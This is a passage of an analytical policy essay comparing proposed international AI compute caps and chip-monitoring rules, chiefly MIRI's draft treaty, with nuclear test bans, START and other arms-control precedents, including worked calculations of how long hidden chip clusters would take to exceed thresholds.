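A separate article of MIRI's draft bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and the list of approved techniques is meant to keep new methods out of permitted runs. Inspectors would also watch medium-sized runs for signs of algorithmic progress, so that the technical body could lower the thresholds. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He suggests that inspectors keep track of researchers and regularly interview them about their work, but concedes that governments may refuse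 inspectors access to classified programmes, and that tracking people would achieve much less once AI systems can do the research themselves.

The test bans have no counterpart to this, since they forbid explosions but leave weapon designers free to continue calculations and laboratory experiments. The 1974 precedent therefore supports only part of MIRI's scheme, and the cap depends on the other part to stay effective for long. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some way of updating it, and not as an end in itself. The 10^22 line in Article IV fits this advice well. The 10^24 line, the one modelled on a test ban, mostly does not, although the technical body can revise it.

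### Where a training run begins and ends

Training is harder to divide into units than nuclear testing, because an explosion happens once, in one place. Article IV sets its limits per run, and the draft's definitions do not count successive runs on the same model together. A developer might fine-tune one model ten times and use 9×10^22 FLOP each time. No single run would break the post-training limit, but the total would be nine times that limit. The inspectors could stop this, because each run would need their approval, but the restriction would then depend on their judgement rather than on the numerical limit.

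The chip rules don't fully close this gap. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, on the reasoning that an illegally large run would take too long on so few chips. That is true of the main cap, which 16 H100s would take about two years to reach. But at full rated speed, they could reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Although real chips would be slower, a small group could still break that limit within about half a year on hardware it need not declare.

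Aguirre, by contrast, counts the original model's training compute towards a fine-tuned model's total, along with the compute used for fine-tuning and preparing the data. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, the total includes the large model's training compute too. He excludes discarded trial models. Existing law has also tended to use cumulative totals. The EU AI Act, for example, counts all compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds no settled view on whether a threshold should cover only pre-training or also the compute that developers use afterwards.

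This disagreement has practical consequences because a growing share of a model's ability comes from outside the main training run. Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model using a small fraction of the original compute. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work on a question for longer, as "reasoning" models do. This is inference, which MIRI's definition of training excludes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects substantial danger to come from post-training or inference on existing models, and calls a restriction on large runs "imprecise". It still finds the idea worth studying, because such a restriction may be more politically and technically feasible than better-targeted rules when the parties distrust each other.

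Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference if it could raise a model to dangerous levels. He adds that such inference might need so much compute that only large sites could run it, and inspectors would already be watching those. If he is right, the existing monitoring would cover most of the problem. But a site that the coalition monitors for prohibited training would also have to report what its models were working on and for how long, and Article IV doesn't limit that.

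A developer may also use distributed training to split one large run across many locations, with each group of chips small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett's possible responses include limiting the memory of unmonitored groups, lowering the limit on their size, and having internet providers help look for suspicious data transfers. Each makes the agreement more intrusive, and he admits that a competent evader might get past the providers.

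The second premise is still partly true. A state still needs a large amount of training to build a leading model from scratch, and for now that training usually takes place on many chips in one location. But models above the cap already exist, and a state can improve them by other means. A comparable nuclear treaty would limit test explosions while anyone could download and modify a working 15-megaton bomb.

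### What a number settles

The third premise holds up better than the other two. If Article IV banned "dangerous" training instead, governments would argue about every large run, and a developer could always claim good intentions. With a numerical limit, inspectors only have to establish how large the run was. The draft also removes the question of intent by presuming that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. The 1963 treaty did much the same when it banned peaceful explosions along with weapon tests.

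The size of a training run is also easier to predict than the yield of a nuclear test. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP in advance from the code and the chips, and inspectors can check the figure afterwards. Weapon designers sometimes got the yield of a new device wrong.

But a numerical cap prevents only some disputes. The parties still have to agree on how high to set it and how to count, and MIRI's rule about number formats and Aguirre's rule about distillation show how much detail the counting could involve. MIRI and Aguirre both want to prevent superintelligence, but their caps differ by a factor of a thousand. And every exception for medical or safety research requires judging a run's purpose, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary. A government that wanted a larger run would have a reason to describe it as medical.

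### Other comparisons with test bans

Few other supporters of a training cap or pause cite a test ban as their model. Even MIRI gives the comparison only a few sentences, in an appendix to Scher and colleagues' paper. The conference version, published in 2026, keeps the thresholds but omits the appendices.

Most of the other comparisons come from sceptics, who argue that training runs are harder to detect than nuclear tests. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause means nothing if cheating is undetectable. It says a state can hardly hide a nuclear test today, even underground, while a training run may look like any other activity in a data centre unless inspectors stand "behind your shoulder". It also dismisses FLOP thresholds as arbitrary and easy to game. *What if Anthropic is right*, a commentary on the technology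 site Techstrong, draws the same contrast and adds that developers can rent compute instead of owning it. Daley also warns about undeclared runs.

The strength of this objection depends on the size of the cap. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October 2026 article by members of a research group that favours a pause, accepts that nobody may ever detect a small model trained on a single computer. It argues, however, that to go well beyond today's leading models, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade the world that the chips were being used for something else. This is a good defence of a cap near the current frontier, such as Aguirre's, but a much weaker defence of MIRI's. Though MIRI's lower cap provides a margin of safety, violations would be harder to detect, because a thousand H100s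 could exceed it within weeks and are far easier to hide than several hundred thousand.

Opponents of a pause on AI training can also use the history of nuclear testing to argue that a temporary pause might become permanent. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom voluntarily stopped testing in 1958, and five years later the Limited Test Ban Treaty permanently banned tests in most environments. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed within weeks, so the moratorium is at least as good an example of a pause that collapsed as of one that became permanent.

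Supporters of a cap more often cite precedents other than test bans. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the 2023 draft, is based partly on the NPT and builds on an earlier proposal for an international organisation to oversee a moratorium on training runs above a set amount of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop runs above a critical size, and draws on nuclear non-proliferation, chemical weapons control and financial regulation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that START may be the closest precedent.

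*AI Breakout Time*, another post on LessWrong, is modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Breakout is a sudden move from compliance to the forbidden capability. The post proposes stopping AI development far enough below the dangerous level that anyone who cheated would need a long time to reach it, which would give others time to catch them. The Iran deal later broke down, which the post attributes to political pressures and not to the design. Breakout time is a better argument for a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP than the one MIRI takes from the 150-kiloton limit of 1974. That limit was meant to stop larger explosions, and nobody thought that a state testing at 149 kilotons was a few months away from something irreversible. MIRI's cap has to allow for that possibility, and Scher and colleagues defend its level as "breathing room".

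## Why are limits on chips compared with arsenal ceilings?

The training cap that Scher and colleagues propose would be hard to enforce if governments could hide the chips used for training. Article V of their draft therefore deals with the chips, and for most of its steps the paper names a feature of an earlier arms treaty, often one that capped an arsenal. But Article V itself contains no cap, so a state could obey all of it and keep buying chips.

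### What Article V requires

Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they sit in one place, if the links between their housings carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on one task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building make a covered cluster.

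Governments would have 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find every covered cluster in their jurisdiction and bring it into a facility they have declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the scheme. By the same deadline, they would give the agency a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, interconnections and, where available, serial numbers. They would then update the register at least every 90 days.

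Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a country has too many sites to watch, the agency can tell it to merge some.

The register would soon be wrong without rules for chips that move or break. A government would have to give 14 days' notice before transferring chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the agency's approval. To stop governments from reporting chips as scrapped and keeping them, broken and surplus chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction, and nobody could destroy chips unsupervised.

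The article covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Groups below 16 could stay outside declared sites, as long as their owners did not link them together or move them around to avoid monitoring. The wording leaves out groups of exactly 16, such as two eight-chip H100 servers.

Scher and colleagues think centralising chips is currently the only feasible way to monitor them, short of destroying every stockpile, because today's chips have few security features. They expect mechanisms built into chips could make remote monitoring reliable after two to five more years of development. Governments would then need more time to produce new chips or retrofit old ones.

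### What the draft takes from earlier treaties

| Step in Article V | Precedents that Scher and colleagues cite |
|---|---|
| Declare and list the clusters | 1922 naval treaty: inventories of capital ships and their tonnage, with notice of replacements. START I: exchange of site coordinates and diagrams |
| Keep AI chips apart from other hardware | START I: no ICBMs at space-launch facilities |
| Inspect sites, records and transfers | START I: hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. Chemical Weapons Convention: 97 declared production facilities. IAEA: over 700 monitored nuclear facilities |
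| Do not hide or split up clusters | SALT I, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, INF and START I: no interference with national technical means |

The START I rule on space-launch sites is the closest match. A rocket that launches satellites looks much like one that carries warheads, so keeping them apart made inspectors' work easier. AI chips in a hall full of ordinary servers pose a similar problem for inspectors. Scher and colleagues include a similar rule for AI chips but say it is not strictly necessary, since many data centres already mix the two kinds of hardware and separating them might cost more than it saves.

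The rule on national technical means fits chips less well. In the Cold War treaties it mainly protected satellites, which could count silos. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that the largest, above 100,000, are hard to hide because of their size and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. From 10,000 chips down to the threshold of 16, the scheme would depend increasingly on sales records, domestic police, whistleblowers and inspectors, and satellites would help little.

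The earlier online version of MIRI's draft contains the standard promise not to interfere with other parties' national technical means, but it also extends the term to include cyber capabilities. Read literally, the clause might require a government to tolerate foreign hackers who were checking its data centres, although it protects only methods consistent with international law. SALT I required no comparable promise.

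Scher and colleagues describe an alternative in which governments would first declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents, within ten days, and then those above 10,000 over the next thirty days. They compare this with another precedent, the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground tests. The drawback they see is that states would have longer to hide the smaller clusters.

### Inspections without a ceiling

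In START I, site diagrams and inspections helped each side check whether the other had stayed within the treaty's numerical limits. The register in Article V is meant to keep chips where inspectors can see how they are used, and there is no numerical limit to check it against.

The rest of the draft doesn't give a number either. Under Article VI, the agency would track new chips from the factory to their installation in a declared cluster, and production would stop only where tracking was impossible. MIRI's online version would limit chips in other ways, by banning research into more efficient chips and better ways of making them, and by requiring operators to switch off any hardware that inspectors could not adequately verify. Its council could also make a state give up AI hardware, but this cut would only be a penalty for breaking the treaty.

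Scher and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which governments would dismantle the chips and the supply chain behind them. They acknowledge that leaving the chips in existence might make breakout quick, because a state that abandoned the agreement would already have what it needed, whereas rebuilding after dismantlement might take a decade or more. They chose the more permissive rule to keep existing AI models available for safe uses, and they hope that verification and a credible threat of enforcement will make up for the shorter warning.

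Scher and colleagues use START's numbers to support Article IV and its inspections to support Article V, so neither article follows START as a whole.

Article V is closer to the IAEA's inspections in states without nuclear weapons, which may hold large amounts of nuclear material for peaceful purposes. START is still useful evidence that two hostile powers will open military sites to each other. The NPT provides no such evidence, because the nuclear-armed states are not subject to the same inspections. START provides little evidence about whether governments would accept fewer chips, which Article V does not require.

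### Proposals that cap or cut numbers

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has suggested a much blunter deal in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reached some level of capability. He thinks a well-executed comprehensive agreement would probably be better, because chips could still be used for safety research and ordinary economic work. But inspectors could confirm that a chip had been destroyed far more easily than they could establish that a working chip was not being used to advance AI.

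In the discussion that followed, one participant recommended START and New START as possible analogies. Another called the analogy bad because warheads beyond those needed for deterrence contribute nothing to a state's economy, unless someone converts their highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel, whereas even very old AI chips can do useful civilian work. Someone replied that this distinction is worth keeping in mind but does not make the analogy a bad one, because people who have never heard of START are better off knowing about it.

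That reply supports using START as background more than as evidence. Dismantling missiles cost the superpowers something, but neither government had been earning money from them. Destroying a million H100s would write off roughly $31 billion of hardware, at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, plus whatever the chips would have earned. START gives some reason to think that rivals could verify such a cut, but almost no reason to think that they would accept the financial loss.

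Greenblatt's deal also leaves the hardest judgement for later, since the two governments would have to agree on when AI had reached the level that triggered the destruction. START I needed no such trigger, because its reductions were due by fixed deadlines after the treaty took effect.

Other proposals limit compute, mostly without mentioning arsenal ceilings. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends Plan A, which includes a register of chips, inspections and one compute ceiling for all AI companies, with shares of compute for other countries that join. The project's announcement doesn't mention an arms treaty.

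Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, instead compares the rules with American controls on drugs such as Xanax, whose makers and pharmacies must also register and submit to inspection. The post also describes something closer to a production ceiling. The plan estimates that 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, could train one leading model. If output of consumer devices seemed likely to double, governments might set a total and let firms trade shares of it, or require chips that cannot train AI. At current growth rates, output would double in the mid-2030s.

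A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who had worked on the scenario, prefers a variant called "Plan A*". Governments would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of compute, which the commenter thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Of these ideas, this would be the closest to an arsenal ceiling, but the commenter doesn't cite any such ceiling.

The United States has already written national limits on chips into a regulation. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen could buy freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes were effectively banned from buying, and the rest could buy subject to caps. Dodge and Hochberg report that the Commerce Department withdrew the rule in 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it "would have stifled American innovation".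 The rule has little in common with SALT or START because it was a unilateral export control that did not bind the country that set the caps.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would give each of the most advanced chips a unique identifier and record it in a registry. Members could not use these chips for excessively risky training, and non-members would have only restricted access to them. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that chip owners report their computation to an agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would agree legally binding limits with its member states.

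| Proposal | What it would limit | Arsenal ceiling cited |
|---|---|---|
| Article V of the MIRI draft | Location and monitoring of chips | 1922 naval treaty, SALT I, START I |
| Greenblatt's deal | Number of chips, through destruction | None in the proposal; START and New START in the discussion |
| Plan A | Compute available to each company; possibly output of consumer chips | None in the announcement or the blog post |
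| Plan A* | Supply of compute | None |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Use of advanced chips and access to them | None in the title, which names the IAEA and the NPT |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Amount of computation | None for this step, which follows the IAEA |

In these cases, the draft that cites arsenal ceilings in most detail does not cap chips, and the proposals that would cap chips or compute mostly cite something else or nothing.

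### What a chip ceiling would have to count

In a passage they say an AI model largely drafted, Dodge and Hochberg argue that applying "count-and-cap" rules to AI is a category error. They write that states compete over GPU-hours (hours of work by the processors), trained models, engineers and electricity, and that none of these is open to inspections or ceilings. A trained model is indeed very hard to count, because it is a file that anyone can copy. But chips are physical objects, and limiting them also limits the GPU-hours available in a year.

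Dodge and Hochberg's own policy, strict export controls that extend to chips already in circulation, assumes that governments can keep track of chips. They cite evidence of leaks, such as a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men over servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips. This evidence is a good reason to doubt that governments could enforce a ceiling, but it doesn't show that nobody could define one.

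Any ceiling would need a list of what counts toward it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, points out that an agreement must specify which chip types to track, and it leaves consumer processors outside its own scope. Scher and colleagues say that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they propose counting any group of chips that could train or run AI and exceeds the size threshold. That works for a rule about sites, but a national ceiling would also have to specify whether to include millions of gaming processors in separate homes.

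Ceilings on chips are also harder to apply than ceilings on missiles because one country can use chips located in another. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. If those chips were in a third country, a ceiling based on location would count them against that country, even though a Chinese developer was using them. START I could count a missile against the state that had deployed it because that state also controlled its use.

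Negotiators would then have to decide how to weigh chips of different computing power, as START I's negotiators did with bombers. Scher and colleagues use total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. For an H100 working in 16-bit numbers, this is 990 × 16, or 15,840. A chip that did twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers would get the same score.

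Suppose State A owns 100,000 H100s and State B owns the same number of chips, each with a quarter of the H100's processing performance. The table shows the effect of two possible ceilings and how long each stock would take, at full rated speed, to complete a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest runs of 2025.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 |
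| Processing performance per chip | 15,840 | 3,960 |
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Time for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP | 58 days | 234 days |
| Capacity left under a ceiling of 50,000 chips | 50,000 | 12,500 |
| Capacity left under a ceiling of 50,000 H100-equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |

A ceiling of 50,000 chips would look even-handed but leave State A with four times State B's computing capacity. It would also encourage State B to replace its remaining chips with H100s, which would quadruple its capacity without breaking the limit. SALT I had the same weakness, because it limited launchers while the number of warheads grew. A ceiling of 50,000 H100-equivalents would require State A to give up half its chips, while State B would give up none and could buy another 100,000 of its present type.

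Greenblatt's proposal has a related loophole if the fraction refers to the number of chips. A state that owned 50,000 H100s and 50,000 of the weaker chips could scrap all the weaker ones, destroying half its stock but keeping 80% of its computing capacity.

In practice, chip counts can differ greatly from computing capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that China's Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. It calculated that Huawei would even then produce only about 5% as much computing power as NVIDIA. If Huawei raised output to four million chips in 2027, that figure would fall to 2%, because NVIDIA's production was growing faster.

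H100-equivalents are a better unit than chips, but they ignore memory, which Scher and colleagues recognise as important in training, though less so than speed. Two stocks with the same total could therefore differ in how well they train a model, and each government would have a reason to favour a formula that overrated the other side's chips.

### How well each side knows the totals

A ceiling also requires each side to know roughly what the other has. Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate a rival's chip stock to within 5%. This is partly because he doesn't expect governments to start hiding chips until late, so normal records will exist. Another participant in the discussion was less confident, noting that two public estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differed by 50%. A government could also suspect the other side's chipmakers of supplying false records.

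Errors in estimates of a state's chips matter more as cuts get deeper, so near-abolition requires more accurate intelligence than a shallow cut. If rivals miss 5% of a state's chips and it destroys half of those they know about, it keeps 52.5% of its stock instead of the intended 50%. If it destroys 90% of the known chips, it keeps 14.5%, which is 45% more than the intended 10%. If it destroys 99%, it keeps about 6%, six times the intended 1%.

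Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the parties would still have to trust each other's initial declarations and the rules for classifying chips. START I also had to begin with declarations, but an undeclared missile did not make a new kind of weapon possible.

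Whether 99% is enough depends on what the limit is for. Plan A aims to stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead, so a small hidden remainder matters little if the declared projects are much larger. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, and they argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's stock. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated the 2025 stock of specialised AI chips at 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China. One per cent of the combined stock would be about 190,000 chips, more than the roughly 100,000 that CSIS gives for a leading American training run, although the hidden chips would probably be scattered over many small sites.

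The same estimates suggest that a national ceiling would have had to remove about 98% of China's accelerators to prevent even one 100,000-chip run by numbers alone. According to Scher and colleagues, START I required each side to cut its warheads by about two-fifths, phasing out more than 4,000 to reach a limit of 6,000. The same cut would have left China with about 2.8 million accelerators, enough for more than 25 such runs at once, though fewer at equal computing power because Chinese chips are weaker on average. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether a country can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory.

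## Why do some proposals cite both precedents, or neither?

Few proposals pair training caps only with test bans and chip limits only with arsenal ceilings, though these are the obvious nuclear parallels. Scher and colleagues cite both kinds of treaty for both of their main rules, and several other proposals use other kinds of treaties as models instead.

### Crossed citations in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 test ban as a precedent for putting a numerical cap on training, and START I and the 1922 naval treaty as precedents for setting a cap below what the parties already have. The chip rule is closer to an arsenal ceiling, but the precedent for a staged version of it is the 1963 test ban.

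Scher and colleagues explain at the start of their annotations that a past treaty shows governments can carry out a mechanism, but not that the mechanism would work on AI. On that view, they can choose a treaty for each mechanism, and a rule about events need not be modeled on a treaty about events. Nuclear diplomacy also divided its work among several texts. One created the IAEA, the NPT dealt with the spread of weapons, and START dealt with the arsenals. MIRI's draft covers the equivalent work for AI in one document, so it needs several models. Scher and colleagues expect that real governments would again divide the work among several agreements.

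START I and the naval treaty are weaker precedents for Article IV than they look, because they made governments destroy things they owned and Article IV does not. Its cap applies only to new training, so developers could keep running models that already exceed it. In that respect Article IV is closer to the 1974 treaty, under which a state that had already tested a very large warhead could keep the warhead and everything its designers had learned. The loss Article IV does impose is of models not yet built, which has no counterpart in START I.

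START I also regulated events, including missile test flights. The parties had to share almost all the data that sensors transmitted from missiles during these flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent both for monitoring what chips are doing and for testing models that developers have trained with permission. This rule, rather than the treaty's ceilings, may be the most useful part of START I for a training cap.

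Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues do not cite an arsenal ceiling where one would be the natural precedent. Article VI would let the council limit the number of AI chips made each year, at a level it chooses, so that no state could build up enough spare capacity for a quick breakout. As precedents, they cite various export controls and the INF Treaty's inspections of former missile factories, but no treaty that capped production. In the note on Article IV they promise to discuss precedents for numerical limits on breakout under Article V, but the note on Article V names none.

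The draft puts its harshest limit on chips on a state that withdraws. The state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or permanently disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found nothing comparable in the withdrawal clauses of earlier treaties. A state that withdrew from the 1963 test ban could keep its whole arsenal.

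### Why the cap and the chip limit need each other

The duration of a training run is its size divided by the combined speed of its chips. Sixteen H100s, each running at 990 trillion operations a second, together perform about 1.4×10^21 operations a day. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in 7.3 days and the cap of 10^24 in two years.

These times are more realistic than they may seem. An H100 is rated at 990 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers and about twice that for 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half the rated speed, which also comes to 990 trillion, and they call this assumption realistic but optimistic. Training in 16 bits at half the rated speed would take four years.

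The table applies the same speed to larger hidden groups. The last column uses the approximate size of the largest runs of 2025.

| Unmonitored H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 1.6 years |

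A proposal for a training cap borrows from START mainly because an agreement has to find the chips before it can enforce the cap. A thousand hidden chips could break the cap in under two weeks, so it would be nearly unenforceable without a chip limit. The parties to the 1963 treaty could detect explosions from a distance and did not need to count each other's warheads, but nobody has a comparable way to detect a training run on a thousand chips. The chip limit also needs the cap, because otherwise inspectors would monitor the chips with no training limit to enforce.

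The chip limit also depends on the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 partly because it fits their FLOP thresholds. With a higher cap, the chip limit could be much looser. If an unmonitored group should need two years to break the cap, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow groups of 160 H100s. Aguirre's example cap of 10^27 would allow 16,000, and intelligence services could probably find a site of that size. The search for small clusters, the most intrusive part of the MIRI scheme, is therefore a result of the low cap.

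Better algorithms would tighten both limits together. If the FLOP needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year, so does the largest group of chips that inspectors can safely ignore. Sixteen H100s would become about five after one year, fewer than two after two, and less than a single chip after three. Scher and colleagues conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, which is one of their reasons for also restricting research. The director-general's emergency powers cover both cluster size and the FLOP thresholds.

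An arsenal ceiling differs from a chip limit because a state with 1,600 missiles cannot enlarge its arsenal by waiting, while a small group of chips can do a large computation if it runs for long enough. The chip limit therefore bounds the size of a secret run only for a given length of time. Runs cannot be extended indefinitely, though, since AI chips typically last only a few years and a method that takes two years to try out is poorly suited to research.

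### Treaties with many members

Most of the treaties that limited arsenals, and the 1974 limit on tests, had two parties. People who fear superintelligence usually think two would be too few. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. That gives people who reason this way grounds to look at treaties that nearly every government has joined.

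The 2023 draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and parts of its text follow the NPT almost phrase by phrase.

| Subject | NPT | 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Opening reason | "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war" | "the catastrophic consequences that would be visited upon all humankind" by an AI disaster |
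| Arms race | Parties will negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament | Parties will negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race and preventing future ones |
| Review | Conference every five years, to see that the treaty's purposes "are being realised" | Conference at least once a year, with the same purpose |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice, if extraordinary events have jeopardised supreme interests | Six months' notice, on the same grounds |
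| Duties | Different for states with and without nuclear weapons | The same for every party |

The withdrawal formula was in the 1963 test ban before it was in the NPT, so the 2023 draft contains test-ban language even though it does not cite a test ban.

The NPT lets five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons for the time being, and a compute treaty on that pattern would exempt the leading AI countries. Miotti and Wasil's main rule has no such exemption. Every party would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP. Systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would need safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Much of the proposal's structure comes from the NPT, but a ban on possession that applies to everyone is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

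That ban also makes the 2023 draft much stricter than MIRI's, even though both begin at 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, so governments would have had to withdraw it. Miotti and Wasil cite neither START I nor the naval treaty, though either would have been an apt precedent, since the parties would be giving up something they already had.

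The two caps may not be the same size. MIRI counts in 16-bit operations, whereas the 2023 draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting others. If inspectors converted by the number of bits, a run of 2×10^24 16-bit operations would be exactly at the 2023 cap but twice MIRI's.

The 2023 draft would require governments to report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, but it gives no figure for what counts as large. A single H100 could pass the lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP in about twelve days, if 16-bit operations count. Regulating runs of that size would require rules that cover single chips, and the draft has none. Scher and colleagues set their lower threshold ten times higher and tied it to a number of chips, which looks like an improvement.

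The 2023 draft could nonetheless begin as a bilateral treaty, because it would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it. Those two states would not have to be the United States and China.

Multilateral treaties also provide a record of governments imposing rules on private companies, which own most AI chips. START I does not, because it dealt with missiles that governments owned. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to domestic firms, and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol.

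### Models for other purposes

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, also borrows from nuclear institutions, but with a different aim. Belfield wants governments to require extra scrutiny of training runs above a threshold, currently about 10^26 FLOP, and to let them go ahead if regulators are satisfied. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules and audit compliance. Like the IAEA, it would both spread the technology's benefits and guard against its misuse. A test ban would be the wrong model, because the agency is supposed to promote advanced AI as well as make it safe.

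Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement borrows its export rule from Article III of the NPT, which bars parties from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to states without IAEA safeguards. Members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to states that the AI agency had not found compliant. In this comparison, chips correspond to uranium and training runs to enrichment. He argues that chips would be easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the dual-use items that nuclear exporters watch has between 6 and 59. Withholding new chips would also hurt quickly, because old ones go out of date within a few years.

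The mechanism works only if the suppliers, mostly American allies, agree. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely start without China. He therefore relies little on precedents in which two rivals limited themselves, although a footnote mentions New START's monitoring provisions as a possible inspiration. He accepts that critics could call the agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, for dividing the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. He answers that American export controls already exclude many countries and that his scheme would at least offer them a way back in. That is a reasonable argument for preferring the scheme to the status quo, but it would not reassure a government that wants the United States to accept limits too.

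Scher's talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, uses precedents most loosely. It lists the NPT and the other global treaties alongside the American and Soviet agreements, which he says reduced stockpiles and ended some kinds of testing. He does not compare the test bans to limits on training, or the stockpile cuts to limits on chips. He returns to START only to illustrate why each side would want to check on the other, comparing the closing of a data centre to the scrapping of weapons. He uses the Chemical Weapons Convention as his model for inspections at short notice.

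Scher acknowledged the list's limits. He said the market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned was worth about $10 billion, while NVIDIA's shares alone were worth $4 trillion. The size of a market and the value of a company are not directly comparable, and he put the real gap at very roughly thirty times. He also named a difference that would favour a treaty, which is that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would destroy its maker as well. A government that believed this would have less reason to cheat than the parties to START had, though persuading governments of it is the hard part.

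The talk described an earlier version of MIRI's rules, which let groups of up to eight H100-equivalents go unmonitored. Eight H100s would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. By November, Scher and colleagues had raised the limit to 16, which cut the time to two years, and they wrote that governments might have to go back to eight.

The table lists these proposals alongside others that cite a different treaty or none, and omits people who mention a precedent only as a warning.

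| Proposal | Rule | Treaty or body cited | What the citation is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Article IV | No training run above 10^24 FLOP | 1974 test ban; 1922 naval treaty and START I | A numerical limit; a limit below existing levels |
| MIRI draft, Article V | Groups above 16 H100-equivalents kept at declared sites | 1922 naval treaty, START I, Chemical Weapons Convention, IAEA; 1963 test ban | Declarations and inspections; a possible phase-in |
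| MIRI draft, Article VI | Tracking of new chips, with an optional cap on yearly output | INF Treaty; no arsenal ceiling | Monitoring of factories |
| 2023 draft treaty | No AI system above 10^24 FLOP | NPT, Chemical Weapons Convention | General principles |
| Belfield, International AI Agency | Common standards and audits for the largest runs | IAEA | Design of the agency |
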